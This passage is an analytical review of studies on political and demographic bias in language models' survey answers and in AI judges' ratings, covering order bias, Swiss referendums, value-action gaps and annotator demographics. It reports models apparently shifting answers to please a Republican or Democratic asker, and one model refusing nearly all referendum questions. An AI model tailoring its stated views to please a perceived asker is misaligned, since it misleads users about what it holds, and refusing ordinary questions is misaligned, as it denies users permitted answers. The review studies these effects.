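The most damaging evidence comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). The researchers gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions concern facts about a person, such as whether they have health insurance or gave birth in the past year. As Santurkar and colleagues had done, the researchers read the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters. They then compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

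They measured how evenly the answers were spread using normalized entropy. For a question with $k$ options that have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, this is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy is 1 when all the options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. A yes-no question that splits people 50–50 has an entropy of 1, and one that splits them 95–5 has an entropy of 0.29. The entropy of people's answers varied widely between questions, since the population has about as many men as women but few people gave birth in the past year. The entropy of a given model's answers was similar across questions and depended more on the model's size.

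Much of this came from the letters labeling the options. In one illustration, a model is given the question about giving birth with "yes" as option A, and it assigns A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "no" as option A, it assigns A 0.80 and B 0.15. When each pair is rescaled to sum to 100%, the probability of "yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, which average to 52%. All the models had a substantial bias of this kind. It was strongest in the small ones, and tuning with human feedback did not remove it.

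When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over different orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to uniform than people's. Even GPT-4's answers, which came closest to the Census figures, were nearer to a uniform distribution than to those figures on 19 of the 25 questions.

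Flat answers can produce an apparent opinion skew on their own. Suppose a model has no opinion and gives each of four ordered options a probability of 0.25. One group is divided, with shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. A second group mostly agrees, with shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. By the OpinionQA formula, the model's alignment is 0.95 with the divided group and 0.64 with the united one, so its opinion skew towards the divided group is 0.31. If the united group held the opposite view, with the same shares in reverse, its score would still be 0.64. The skew comes entirely from how divided each group is, so it doesn't show which side the model takes.

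The same pattern appeared in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models most resembled people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. These groups have the flattest answers in the income, ideology and religion categories. The models least resembled people over 65 and widowed people, who have the least flat answers in their categories. So davinci's high scores for moderates and people on low incomes may have nothing to do with whose writing was in its training data.

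The liberal lean of tuned models is harder to explain this way, because text-davinci-003's answers are nearly unanimous rather than flat. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that its lean could come from order bias instead, but the opinion-survey results they plot are for six Llama models, not for text-davinci-003. On the American questions, the three tuned models among these six followed the pattern only after the researchers averaged over answer orders, which suggests that order bias had made them look more different from the others than they were.

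*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed all countries as similar and near the middle of the scale on almost all of six cultural dimensions. A country whose people really are near the middle would then look well represented even if the models had learned nothing about it.

The judge in Anthropic's constitutional AI experiments was usually a base model. If such a model's survey answers are evenly spread across the options once order bias is removed, any opinion skew in its raw answers would not help predict its labels. Its labels could still be skewed if the arguments on one side are more predictable to it than those on the other.

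### Wording, format and the person asking

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether the wording of survey questions influences models' answers in the same way it influences people's. They made 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Some pairs differed in ways known to sway people, such as beginning a question with "Wouldn't you agree that…". Others differed only by misspellings, which do not change people's answers. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question from each of nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

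No model in the study matched the human pattern on all five biases, and misspellings changed every model's answers. Tuning with human feedback made models less sensitive to the wordings that sway people but more sensitive to misspellings. In 23 of 29 comparisons, misspellings had a larger effect on the tuned Llama models than on the base versions, and the effect was 81% larger on average. These are old models, and some of the misspelled questions were hard to read. But the prompts in preference data come from real users, who also make typing errors, and the study did not test whether such errors change a judge's verdict.

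A model's stance can also depend on the answer format. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models often take a different stance when they must pick an option than when they can answer freely, as recounted in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck et al., 2025). A judge's task falls between these two formats, because it must pick A or B but the options are free-form texts.

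Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the scale and had the models answer either with a number or in words. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Changing the format often had a larger effect than that. A model could therefore appear closer to Germany than to Brazil in one format and closer to Brazil in another.

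Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to preference judging. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, under instructions to keep the content and length the same. The five models then chose the letter they preferred or rated each one separately. The researchers also varied the rating scale, whether the model had to give reasons, and whether it answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They report that these preferences, too, were unstable across formats. If so, a test of whether survey answers carry over to judging has to deal with noise in both the answers and the judgments. The experiment does not show whether models with more individualist survey answers prefer the more individualist letter.

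The asker's stated identity has a larger effect than any of these. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and rose to 85–93% when the asker was described as a progressive Democrat. Describing the asker as an academic researcher changed the share by no more than five percentage points for any model.

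When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker of an ordinary survey question, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most partisan questions, the models said 75% of the time that this asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so these reports suggest but don't prove that the models were trying to please the asker. But choosing options by letter or at random would not explain why the models changed their answers for a Republican asker. These newer models were responding to what the questions meant, so the objection about flat answers applies less to them.

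A judge's prompt contains a principle from the developer and a message from a user, and it is unclear which of these two askers would influence its labels. The user's message often reveals something about their views. A parent who wants to make a teenager go to church, for example, is probably religious. If the judge favors replies the parent would like, it may choose the one that supports requiring church, even though the same model's survey answer is that teenagers should decide for themselves. The bias in its labels would then vary with the users in the dataset, and a survey that doesn't describe an asker would predict it poorly.

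### How much of the variation belongs to the model?

However, one audit found that which model was answering explained over 90% of the variance in political scores, while the phrasing of the questions explained under 2% (Sakhawat et al., *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026, cited in Barmettler, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 2026). If this holds generally, surveys may be good enough to compare models with each other, even if they are flawed measures of a single model.

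This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' result, because they compared the effect of format with differences between countries, while Sakhawat and colleagues compared the effect of phrasing with differences between models. If a new format moved every model's answers by the same amount, it could change which country each model is closest to without changing which model is furthest to the left. Testing whether survey answers predict label bias across models requires only that the differences between models be stable.

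But the 90% depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose scores across a varied set of models have a standard deviation of 1.0, and rewording adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Differences between models then account for 98% of the variance in scores. In a set of similar models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise reduces that share to 64%. The models developers would use as judges may be more like the second set.

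Who is asking also affects some models' answers more than others. The table shows four models' average scores on the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements about politics. Törnberg and Schimmel scored the test from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

| Model | No asker described | Conservative Republican asker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 |
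| GPT-5 | −1.07 | 0.47 |

DeepSeek-R1 was to the left of GPT-4o in the first column and far to the right of it in the second. On the Pew questions, the models that began furthest left generally moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six models. So the order of the models can depend on who seems to be asking, and a test of carry-over relies on that order.

Models usually give the same answer when a question is repeated word for word, which is a much easier test. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models how they would vote on bills before Congress, Supreme Court cases and survey questions. With output randomness set as low as possible, repeated answers agreed almost perfectly (the median kappa was above 0.95). Shuffling the options made little difference except for the smallest model. This suggests that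 order bias is less of a problem for these models than for those Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, although the method also differed, because these models gave a written choice. But a reworded prompt may get a different answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format each added significant variance for most models, and warned that single-pass tests may be much less reliable than they look.

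Averaging over more questions reduces noise that pushes some answers left and others right. This noise mostly cancels out over the 1,500 questions of OpinionQA, but not over the 18 questions behind the economic score in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. Averaging does not remove an influence that pushes every answer the same way, as the imagined asker seems to.

A model's average position can also be a poor guide to its opinions on particular topics. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models which looked moderate overall often had strong positions that cancelled out. The same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. Khan and colleagues similarly found that a model's closeness to a country on some cultural dimensions barely predicted its closeness on others. If labels follow opinions at all, they presumably follow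 the model's opinion on the topic of the prompt. For the parent's question, the relevant survey answers are those about religion and the family, which may lean differently from the model's answers as a whole.

### From a questionnaire to the ballot

A reliable survey score could still fail to predict what a model does in other tasks. In the most direct test of this so far, Barmettler gave models both a political questionnaire and a series of real Swiss referendums.

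The questionnaire was Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. It asks 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and respondents answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". Barmettler used the 67 questions that are not about dividing up a budget. He compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament. All 66 models were in a small region left of the parliament's center. In four of the six parties, members differed from each other more on the main left-right axis than the models did.

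For the second test, Barmettler used 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. He gave nine leading models the text of the official booklet that voters receive about each proposal and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". He tested each model with German, French, Italian and Romansh versions, at three levels of detail. The main analysis used the short German summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time in that version, which left eight models. Swiss parties publish voting recommendations before each referendum, so he could count how often each model's answers matched each party's recommendations.

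He then ordered the parties from left to right: the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Center, the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party. For each model, he calculated the Spearman correlation between a party's place in this order and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right. Across the eight models, the mean was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. The correlation was higher on the referendums for all eight models, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest this test can produce with eight models.

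The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Center on the questionnaire, but agreed with the Center 22 points more on the referendums. This doesn't show that they had become right-wing, because none of the eight referendum correlations was significant on its own and most of the models agreed most with parties in the middle. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both the questionnaire and the referendums.

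Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they see a specific bill with its costs. Left-wing parties recommend voting for change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem to have moved to the right. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time and still shifted, so a habit of voting no can't fully explain the result. Smartvote isn't especially abstract either, since it includes concrete proposals such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs. Its questionnaire also came with arguments for and against each proposal, while the short referendum summaries did not. The two tests also covered different proposals, and models might lean left on one set and not the other even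 if the format were the same.

Memorization could also be part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual majority in 97.9% of the referendums, and its training data may have included the results. A model that repeats memorized outcomes will agree most with the parties that win most often, which in Switzerland tend to be parties of the center. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that memorizing outcomes would not determine which party a model agrees with. Among models with known release dates, agreement with the majority was not significantly lower for referendums held after their release, but there were few such referendums. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the majority in 75% of referendums before its release and 62.5% of the eight after it.

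The study also tested whether differences between models on the questionnaire predicted differences in their votes. This test comes closest to measuring the slope $b$ in the definition of carry-over. The correlation between a model's position on the Smartvote axis and how much more it agreed with the Social Democrats than with the People's Party in the referendums was −0.25 (p = 0.55). Barmettler concludes that models' questionnaire positions and votes are decoupled.

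Eight models are too few for that conclusion. With eight, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.85 or more. An approximate 95% confidence interval around −0.25 runs from −0.81 to 0.55, which includes strong negative and moderate positive correlations. The models also had similar results on the questionnaire, so there was little difference between them for the votes to reflect. Some of the votes were also unreliable. Mistral gave the same answer in all four languages in only half of the referendums, and Llama in 58%, though GPT-5.4 did so in 98%. The result is consistent with questionnaires predicting nothing, but it could easily occur even if they predicted quite well.

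The shift that all eight models shared is firmer evidence about the constant $a$, the tilt that judges have in common. "Left-leaning" described nearly every model well on the questionnaire but poorly on the referendums. A prediction that every judge will favor the left could fail in the same way when the responses are about particular proposals. The behavior of Grok and Mistral may also have a counterpart in judging. A judge that prefers cautious advice to any advice to change things would side with conservatives on some prompts and with liberals on others, depending on which side opposes change.

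### Declared values and chosen actions

Voting in a referendum is still very different from comparing two replies to a user. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a closer task. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people ask for advice about their careers, money, studies, relationships and everyday ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible courses of action for each post, one for each of ten basic values such as security, tradition and benevolence. The researchers used these to make 15,000 questions with four options each. In one, a mother is upset that her son's father will introduce the child to his new partner without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting with the father.

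Ten models from American and Chinese companies and 47 people in the United States chose among these actions and filled in a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Huang and colleagues then compared the values each model or person declared with the values behind their choices. The correlation across the ten values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

Neither figure is precise. With ten values, a single correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and averaging over ten models adds little because their choices in the scenarios correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with each other. The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the people's choices, although individual people differed a great deal. Some options were probably just better advice. If proposing a calm meeting is sensible, most models and most people will choose it, whatever they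 say about the value it stands for.

A judge comparing replies to the same mother would face the same mixture of values and quality. The models also agreed with each other almost perfectly. If ten judges agreed that closely, their labels would have nearly the same skew, so a survey would have almost no differences to predict, even if that skew was large.

Rewording the prompt changed the study's questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average (standard deviation divided by the mean), but the scenario choices by only 2.5%. If verdicts are as stable as the scenario choices, the survey may be noisier than the verdicts. When the researchers named one of the four values and told the models to choose the action that best reflected it, four models did so 88.7% of the time. Models can evidently follow an explicit standard even when it has little to do with the values they declare, which fits the results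 from judges with detailed rubrics.

### Writing about political issues

The lean found in surveys also appears in at least one other task. *IssueBench* measures the stance models take when users ask for help with writing. Röttger and colleagues combined 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots into prompts, such as a request for a blog post about AI regulation. Each issue came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. They gave a sample of these prompts to eight models from late 2024 and had Llama-3.1-70B classify the stance of each text. The classifier often confused "only positive" with "mostly positive" but almost never confused a text in favor with a text against.

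Given a neutral request, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. That stance was sometimes neutral, as on the ethics of abortion. For 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website, placing both on a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favor). The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, averaging about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models were at about −0.5. The website's users were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics.

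The *IssueBench* result fits the surveys better than the Swiss referendum result does. *IssueBench* covers general issues, such as same-sex marriage or carbon emissions, so both results are consistent with a lean that appears on broad topics and fades on specific bills. But the studies differ in country, models and task, and neither was designed to test that idea. *IssueBench* also doesn't show that a model's survey score predicts how far its writing leans. The eight models wrote so similarly that there was little difference between them to predict, as in the advice scenarios.

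The texts with an instructed stance may be the most informative about judging. The models usually complied when a user asked for a positive or a negative text. But the more positive GPT-4o-mini was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote an entirely negative text when asked for one (the correlation across issues was −0.65), and it tended to mention the other side instead. In preference data made from such texts, responses against a model's usual stance would contain more hedging than responses in favor of it. Because judges rate hedged responses lower, they would then favor the usual stance.

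When the model writing the responses usually takes the same side of an issue, the judge also has fewer chances to favor one stance over another. In RLAIF, both responses usually come from the model in training. If 90% of that model's replies on an issue take one side and the rest take the other, two replies drawn at random will disagree only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of pairs, both replies take the same side, so the label depends on differences other than stance.

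## Whose ratings do AI judges match within one country?

Few preference datasets record who the raters were, so researchers can seldom measure label skew directly. PRISM is still unusual in recording its raters' demographics, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). This scarcity may be why most of the evidence comes from a simpler task. People (annotators) rate single texts for qualities such as offensiveness and report their age, race and so on. A model then rates the same texts, and researchers check which group's ratings it matches most closely.

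### Judges with no instructions about whose view to take

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters and came from five families, including Llama and Qwen. The 7,210 texts were 1,992 tweets rated for intimacy, 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and 3,718 work emails rated for politeness. In total, 971 annotators had given them 43,402 ratings, about six per text. The researchers left out groups with too few annotators, such as Hispanic people and people without a high school diploma.

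The judge saw a text and a question with five lettered answers, for example from "not offensive at all" (A) to "very offensive" (E). The researchers took the probability the judge gave each letter and compared these probabilities with each group's ratings of the same text, using OpinionQA's alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

On average, the judges matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.089 for the 11 base models and 0.047 for the 12 tuned ones. The score divides distances on a five-point scale by four, so a gap of 0.047 is about a fifth of a step. Every model was closest to annotators with a college degree when the three tasks were pooled. The judges matched men and women about equally well. The base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most of the tuned ones were closest to the youngest.

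The researchers write in one place that most tuned judges matched White annotators better than Black and Asian ones, and in another that every tuned judge did. Their breakdown by task supports the weaker claim. All 12 tuned judges matched White annotators better than Black annotators on politeness and intimacy, but only 9 did on offensiveness, where the average gap was 0.023. On politeness, half of the tuned judges were closest to Asian annotators. The stronger claim can hold only for the gap between White and Black annotators with the tasks pooled. The education level that the judges matched best also varied by task. All 12 were closest to college graduates on politeness, but 9 were closest to annotators with a high school education or less on offensiveness.

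The larger gap for base models is mostly an artifact of scoring nearly flat answers against groups of different sizes. Suppose a judge gives each of the five options a probability of 0.2, and two members of a group rate the text A and C. The judge scores 0.75 against the two ratings together, but an average of only 0.60 against the same ratings taken separately (0.50 and 0.70). A judge with flat answers therefore seems to match a group better when more of its members have rated each text, which favors White annotators because they were the majority. If a judge instead puts all its probability on one option, its score against a group is exactly the average of its scores against the members. The base models' answers were nearly flat, with a normalized entropy of 0.919, compared with 0.274 for the tuned models.

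Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. This shrank the base models' gaps substantially and reversed a few. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but their race gaps all stayed positive. When the researchers then counted only how often a judge's most likely option was also the group's most common rating, most of the tuned models' race gaps grew. The direction of the race gap is therefore fairly reliable for tuned judges, but its size depends on the measure.

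These checks don't account for differences in the groups' average ratings. On all three tasks, Black annotators gave higher ratings than annotators as a whole, by 0.028 to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that rates every text too low will therefore be further from Black annotators than from White ones, even if it ranks the texts exactly as both groups do. On politeness the judges did rate too low, averaging 0.38 where people averaged 0.58. A preference for the letter A would also lower a judge's ratings, since A was always the lowest rating. The researchers argue that the judges had no such preference, because their probabilities followed the human ratings and A was also the most common human rating. But they used only one order of the options, so it is hard to tell a preference for the letter A from agreement with the human ratings.

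### Why the size of the gap varies between studies

The first of these studies, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. It compared their ratings with the offensiveness and politeness ratings in POPQUORN, which come from a representative sample of Americans and which Occhipinti and colleagues also used. For each text, Sun and colleagues measured the difference between a model's rating and each group's average rating, then used a regression to compare these differences between groups. On both tasks, most models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. On politeness, most were also closer to women's ratings than to men's. Reversing the order of the scale for some open models changed their performance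 little, so a preference for particular letters or numbers is a less likely cause.

However, the number of annotators affects this measure too. If a model rates a text 2 and two people rate it 1 and 3, the model's rating is one point away from each of theirs but equal to their average. Averaging cancels more of these individual differences when a group has more annotators per text, so the measure favors White annotators, who are the majority in POPQUORN.

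Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used the same dataset but compared the models' ratings with those of each individual annotator, which avoids the problem. They sampled three ratings for each of 1,500 comments and 3,717 emails, and tested GPT-4o and Claude. The models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and by 0.14 or 0.15 on politeness. On Occhipinti and colleagues' scale, these gaps would be between 0.035 and 0.055, close to the average gap they found for tuned models. There was no significant gap for Asian annotators. This suggests that the Asian gap in the earlier study came partly from the small number of Asian annotators per text, though the two studies also tested different models.

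Age mattered at least as much as race. The gap between the models' offensiveness ratings and an annotator's grew by about 0.01 points with each year of the annotator's age, so it was about 0.4 points larger for a 60-year-old than for a 20-year-old. Schäfer and colleagues also found that the models' politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to those of more educated people than to those of people who had not finished high school. People without a high school diploma gave only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings, so the estimate rests on very few people. Gender had no significant effect, and demographics as a whole explained little of the variation in the gap.

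### Evidence that demographics matter little

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), by contrast, conclude in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about underrepresenting particular groups. They gave three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) four rating tasks with three prompts each, and counted how often a model gave exactly the same rating as an individual annotator. Two tasks came from POPQUORN, and the other two were about toxic comments.

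Brown and colleagues used their regressions to calculate the probability of a model agreeing with one demographic group over another. These probabilities ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The best predictor of agreement was how much the annotators disagreed with each other about a text, measured by entropy. Models were less likely to match any given person when people's ratings were more divided.

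That result is compatible with label skew. Suppose a judge gives the same rating as 80% of White annotators and 77% of Black annotators on clear texts, and the same rating as 43% and 40% on disputed ones. Whether a text is disputed then explains nearly all of the variation in agreement. But the judge still agrees with White annotators 3 percentage points more often on both kinds of text, and label skew concerns that difference between groups. Removing entropy from the regression changed Brown and colleagues' results very little, so controlling for it did not cause the small demographic effects.

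The studies agree on the direction of the gaps in the data they share. Brown and colleagues' models also tended to agree more with White annotators on both POPQUORN tasks. They agreed more with college graduates on politeness and less with them on offensiveness, the same reversal that Occhipinti and colleagues found in tuned judges. The remaining dispute is over whether a gap of this size matters and whether it appears in other data. A difference of a few percentage points is a poor predictor of whether a model will agree with any one person, but it can add up over thousands of training labels.

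On one of the toxicity tasks, the models agreed more with non-White annotators. The posts came from NLPositionality, a dataset whose annotators volunteered through a website. The annotators judged whether a post was hate speech, while Brown and colleagues asked the models whether it was toxic. Toxicity is the broader category, so the models may have said yes more often and matched the annotators who also said yes more often.

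Brown and colleagues also combined everyone who was not White into one group, which can hide differences within it. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) kept the groups separate in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They used two of the same models and data from the same source, and correlated the models' ratings with each group's average. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.66 for White annotators, 0.65 for Asian, 0.59 for Hispanic and 0.41 for Black annotators. Asian annotators outnumbered Black annotators almost three to one, so their ratings would dominate a combined non-White group. This could hide the lower agreement with Black annotators, but it doesn't explain why the models matched the combined group better than they matched White annotators. The wording of the question or the measure of agreement must account for the rest.

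Alipour and colleagues tried to explain such contradictions. Earlier studies, mostly using one dataset each, had variously found models closest to White people and women, to White people but not women, or to Asian Americans. They combined five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, with 219,359 ratings, and tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only the gap between White and Black annotators was consistent across all five datasets. The models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth. They were slightly closer to Hispanic annotators than to White annotators in one dataset, but closer to White annotators in two others.

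Correlations also tend to be higher for groups with many annotators, because averaging more ratings reduces noise. But the gap also appears in individual ratings. Alipour and colleagues used a regression to predict whether a model's rating exactly matched an annotator's. Ratings from Black annotators were less likely to match than those from White annotators, by 0.071 in log-odds. Since about 60% of all ratings matched, that is slightly less than 2 percentage points. The difference was larger for Asian annotators, at 0.175 or about 4 points, though the correlations had shown no consistent gap for them.

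They then added other factors that might explain the gaps: how much annotators disagreed about the text, how offensive an annotator found it compared with the other people who rated it, and how closely the annotator agreed with their own demographic group. They also controlled for the rating itself. These additions raised the regression's pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 0 means that the predictors don't help, from 0.015 to 0.213. Whether a model matches a given rating therefore depends mostly on things other than gender or race. But the gap for Black annotators grew from 0.071 to 0.118 (almost 3 percentage points).

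The gap may have grown after the adjustment because models tend to rate texts as offensive, and so match annotators who do the same. Black annotators gave higher offensiveness ratings in Occhipinti and colleagues' data. If they also did so in these five datasets, their ratings would have been closer to the models', which would have partly hidden the gap until the researchers adjusted for this tendency.

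A developer who wants to know whose ratings a judge will reproduce needs the unadjusted gap, since the annotators' sensitivity is part of their view. Adjustment is needed to find out whether the gap comes from the judge or from how a dataset assigned texts to annotators. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted gap shows that a model's opinions are the cause.

### Telling the judge whose view to take

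If a judge matches some groups' ratings less well, a developer might try telling it to rate as a member of one of those groups. Sun and colleagues did this by naming a group in the question, as in "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?". Naming Black people improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black annotators would find a text but made no difference to GPT-4's. It made both models' predictions of politeness ratings worse.

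Occhipinti and colleagues put a profile before the question, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", and compared how well the judge matched a group's ratings with and without that group's profile. Base models matched every group better when given its profile. The average effect on tuned models was close to zero, but their match improved for some groups and worsened for others. A Black profile lowered tuned models' match with Black annotators by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest loss was 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132), for the profile of a Black woman on offensiveness. On politeness, no minority profile lowered the match.

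The average ratings help to explain this. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the average for all annotators, while a Black profile raised the tuned judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but a woman's profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated politeness below the average, but an Asian profile raised the judges' ratings. The judges' ratings seem to reflect a general expectation about how people from the named groups react, and that expectation was often wrong.

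The more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the less the judge matched the group (correlation −0.93). For politeness, the correlation was positive (0.75). The judges had initially rated the emails too low, so raising the ratings brought them closer to almost anyone's. A better score is therefore weak evidence that the judge has learned anything about the group. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but profiles were no more effective on them. Rewording the prompt so that the model stated its profile in the first person made the tuned models' results worse.

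These experiments tested the effect of instructions, so they provide little evidence about the judge's default ratings. But they show that when a judge underrepresents a group in its offensiveness ratings, telling it to imitate that group may increase the error.

### Recognizing a stance and preferring it

The studies on politics don't measure whose ratings AI judges match. Khetan and Khetan's judges scored three test texts. They gave the left-leaning text an average of 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, so they clearly told the texts apart. They placed the balanced text at 15.5, somewhat left of center, but the scoring scheme is a simpler explanation for that result than a shared political lean.

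The overall score adds up ten traits, each of which counts toward the left or the right. "Nuanced pragmatism", a tendency to balance competing values, counts as left, and moral certainty counts as right. A balanced text will usually have a lot of the first and little of the second. If it scored 18 out of 20 for nuance, 4 out of 20 for moral certainty and exactly in the middle on the other eight traits, it would total 13. So a judge with no lean could give a balanced text a score close to 15.5. With only one text of each kind, it is also impossible to tell whether −62.3 is further from zero than 50.1 because of the judges or because the right-leaning text was more extreme.

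Judging where a text falls on the political spectrum is different from judging how good it is, so a judge's accuracy at placing texts doesn't show whether it prefers one side. One of the two replies tells the parent that a family may reasonably expect its children to attend church. A judge could correctly identify that reply as the more conservative and still choose it as the more helpful. Another judge could place both replies at the same point on the scale and choose the permissive one every time.

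The same applies to *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), in which three judges placed 13 models' answers to policy dilemmas on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). When the prompts revealed nothing about the user, the judges ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.91 between any two judges. The judges could still share a political bias, but Fu and colleagues assume only that any such bias stays about the same across conditions. This is reasonable for measuring how far answers move when a user reveals an identity or opinion. Human ratings are not a very reliable standard for this task either. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), three people labeled political documents as left, center or right, with an agreement rate of 64.0%.

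Ratings of quality would be closer to a preference. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites Rotaru and colleagues, who found that language models tend to rate left-leaning news outlets as more credible, authoritative and objective than right-leaning ones. A judge with that tendency might favor a reply that cites a left-leaning outlet. But outlets differ in accuracy as well as politics, so the ratings could reflect either, and the model may be relying on an outlet's reputation. None of these studies had judges choose between liberal and conservative replies of similar quality.

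### How the gaps compare with the survey results

The table compares which groups models resembled in surveys with which groups' ratings AI judges matched. The survey results come mainly from Santurkar and colleagues.

| Trait | Survey answers | Ratings of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Tuned models usually closer to liberals and Democrats | No measurements in these studies |
| Education | OpenAI's tuned models closer to the well educated | Tuned judges closer to college graduates on politeness, but usually to the less educated on offensiveness |
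| Age | No close match with people over 65 | GPT-4o and Claude further from older annotators on offensiveness; most tuned open-weight judges closest to the youngest, base judges to the oldest |
| Race | Not a main finding | Closer to White than to Black annotators |
| Income and religion | OpenAI's tuned models closer to people who were well off and not religious | No measurements in these studies |

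Survey answers and preference ratings agree best on age, at least for tuned models. For base models, the two disagree. Santurkar and colleagues' base models least resembled people over 65 in their survey answers, while Occhipinti and colleagues' base judges gave ratings closest to those of the oldest annotators, who were in their sixties. Neither result is much evidence of the models' views, because answers spread nearly evenly across the options can produce both.

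If a model's survey answers were closer to those of college graduates, one would predict that its ratings would be too. That prediction holds for politeness but is usually wrong for the offensiveness of Reddit comments. This reversal appears in two studies with different models and measures, so it's unlikely to be chance. It may still come from the POPQUORN data, since both studies used the same ratings. A single overall survey score could not have predicted opposite education gaps on the two tasks.

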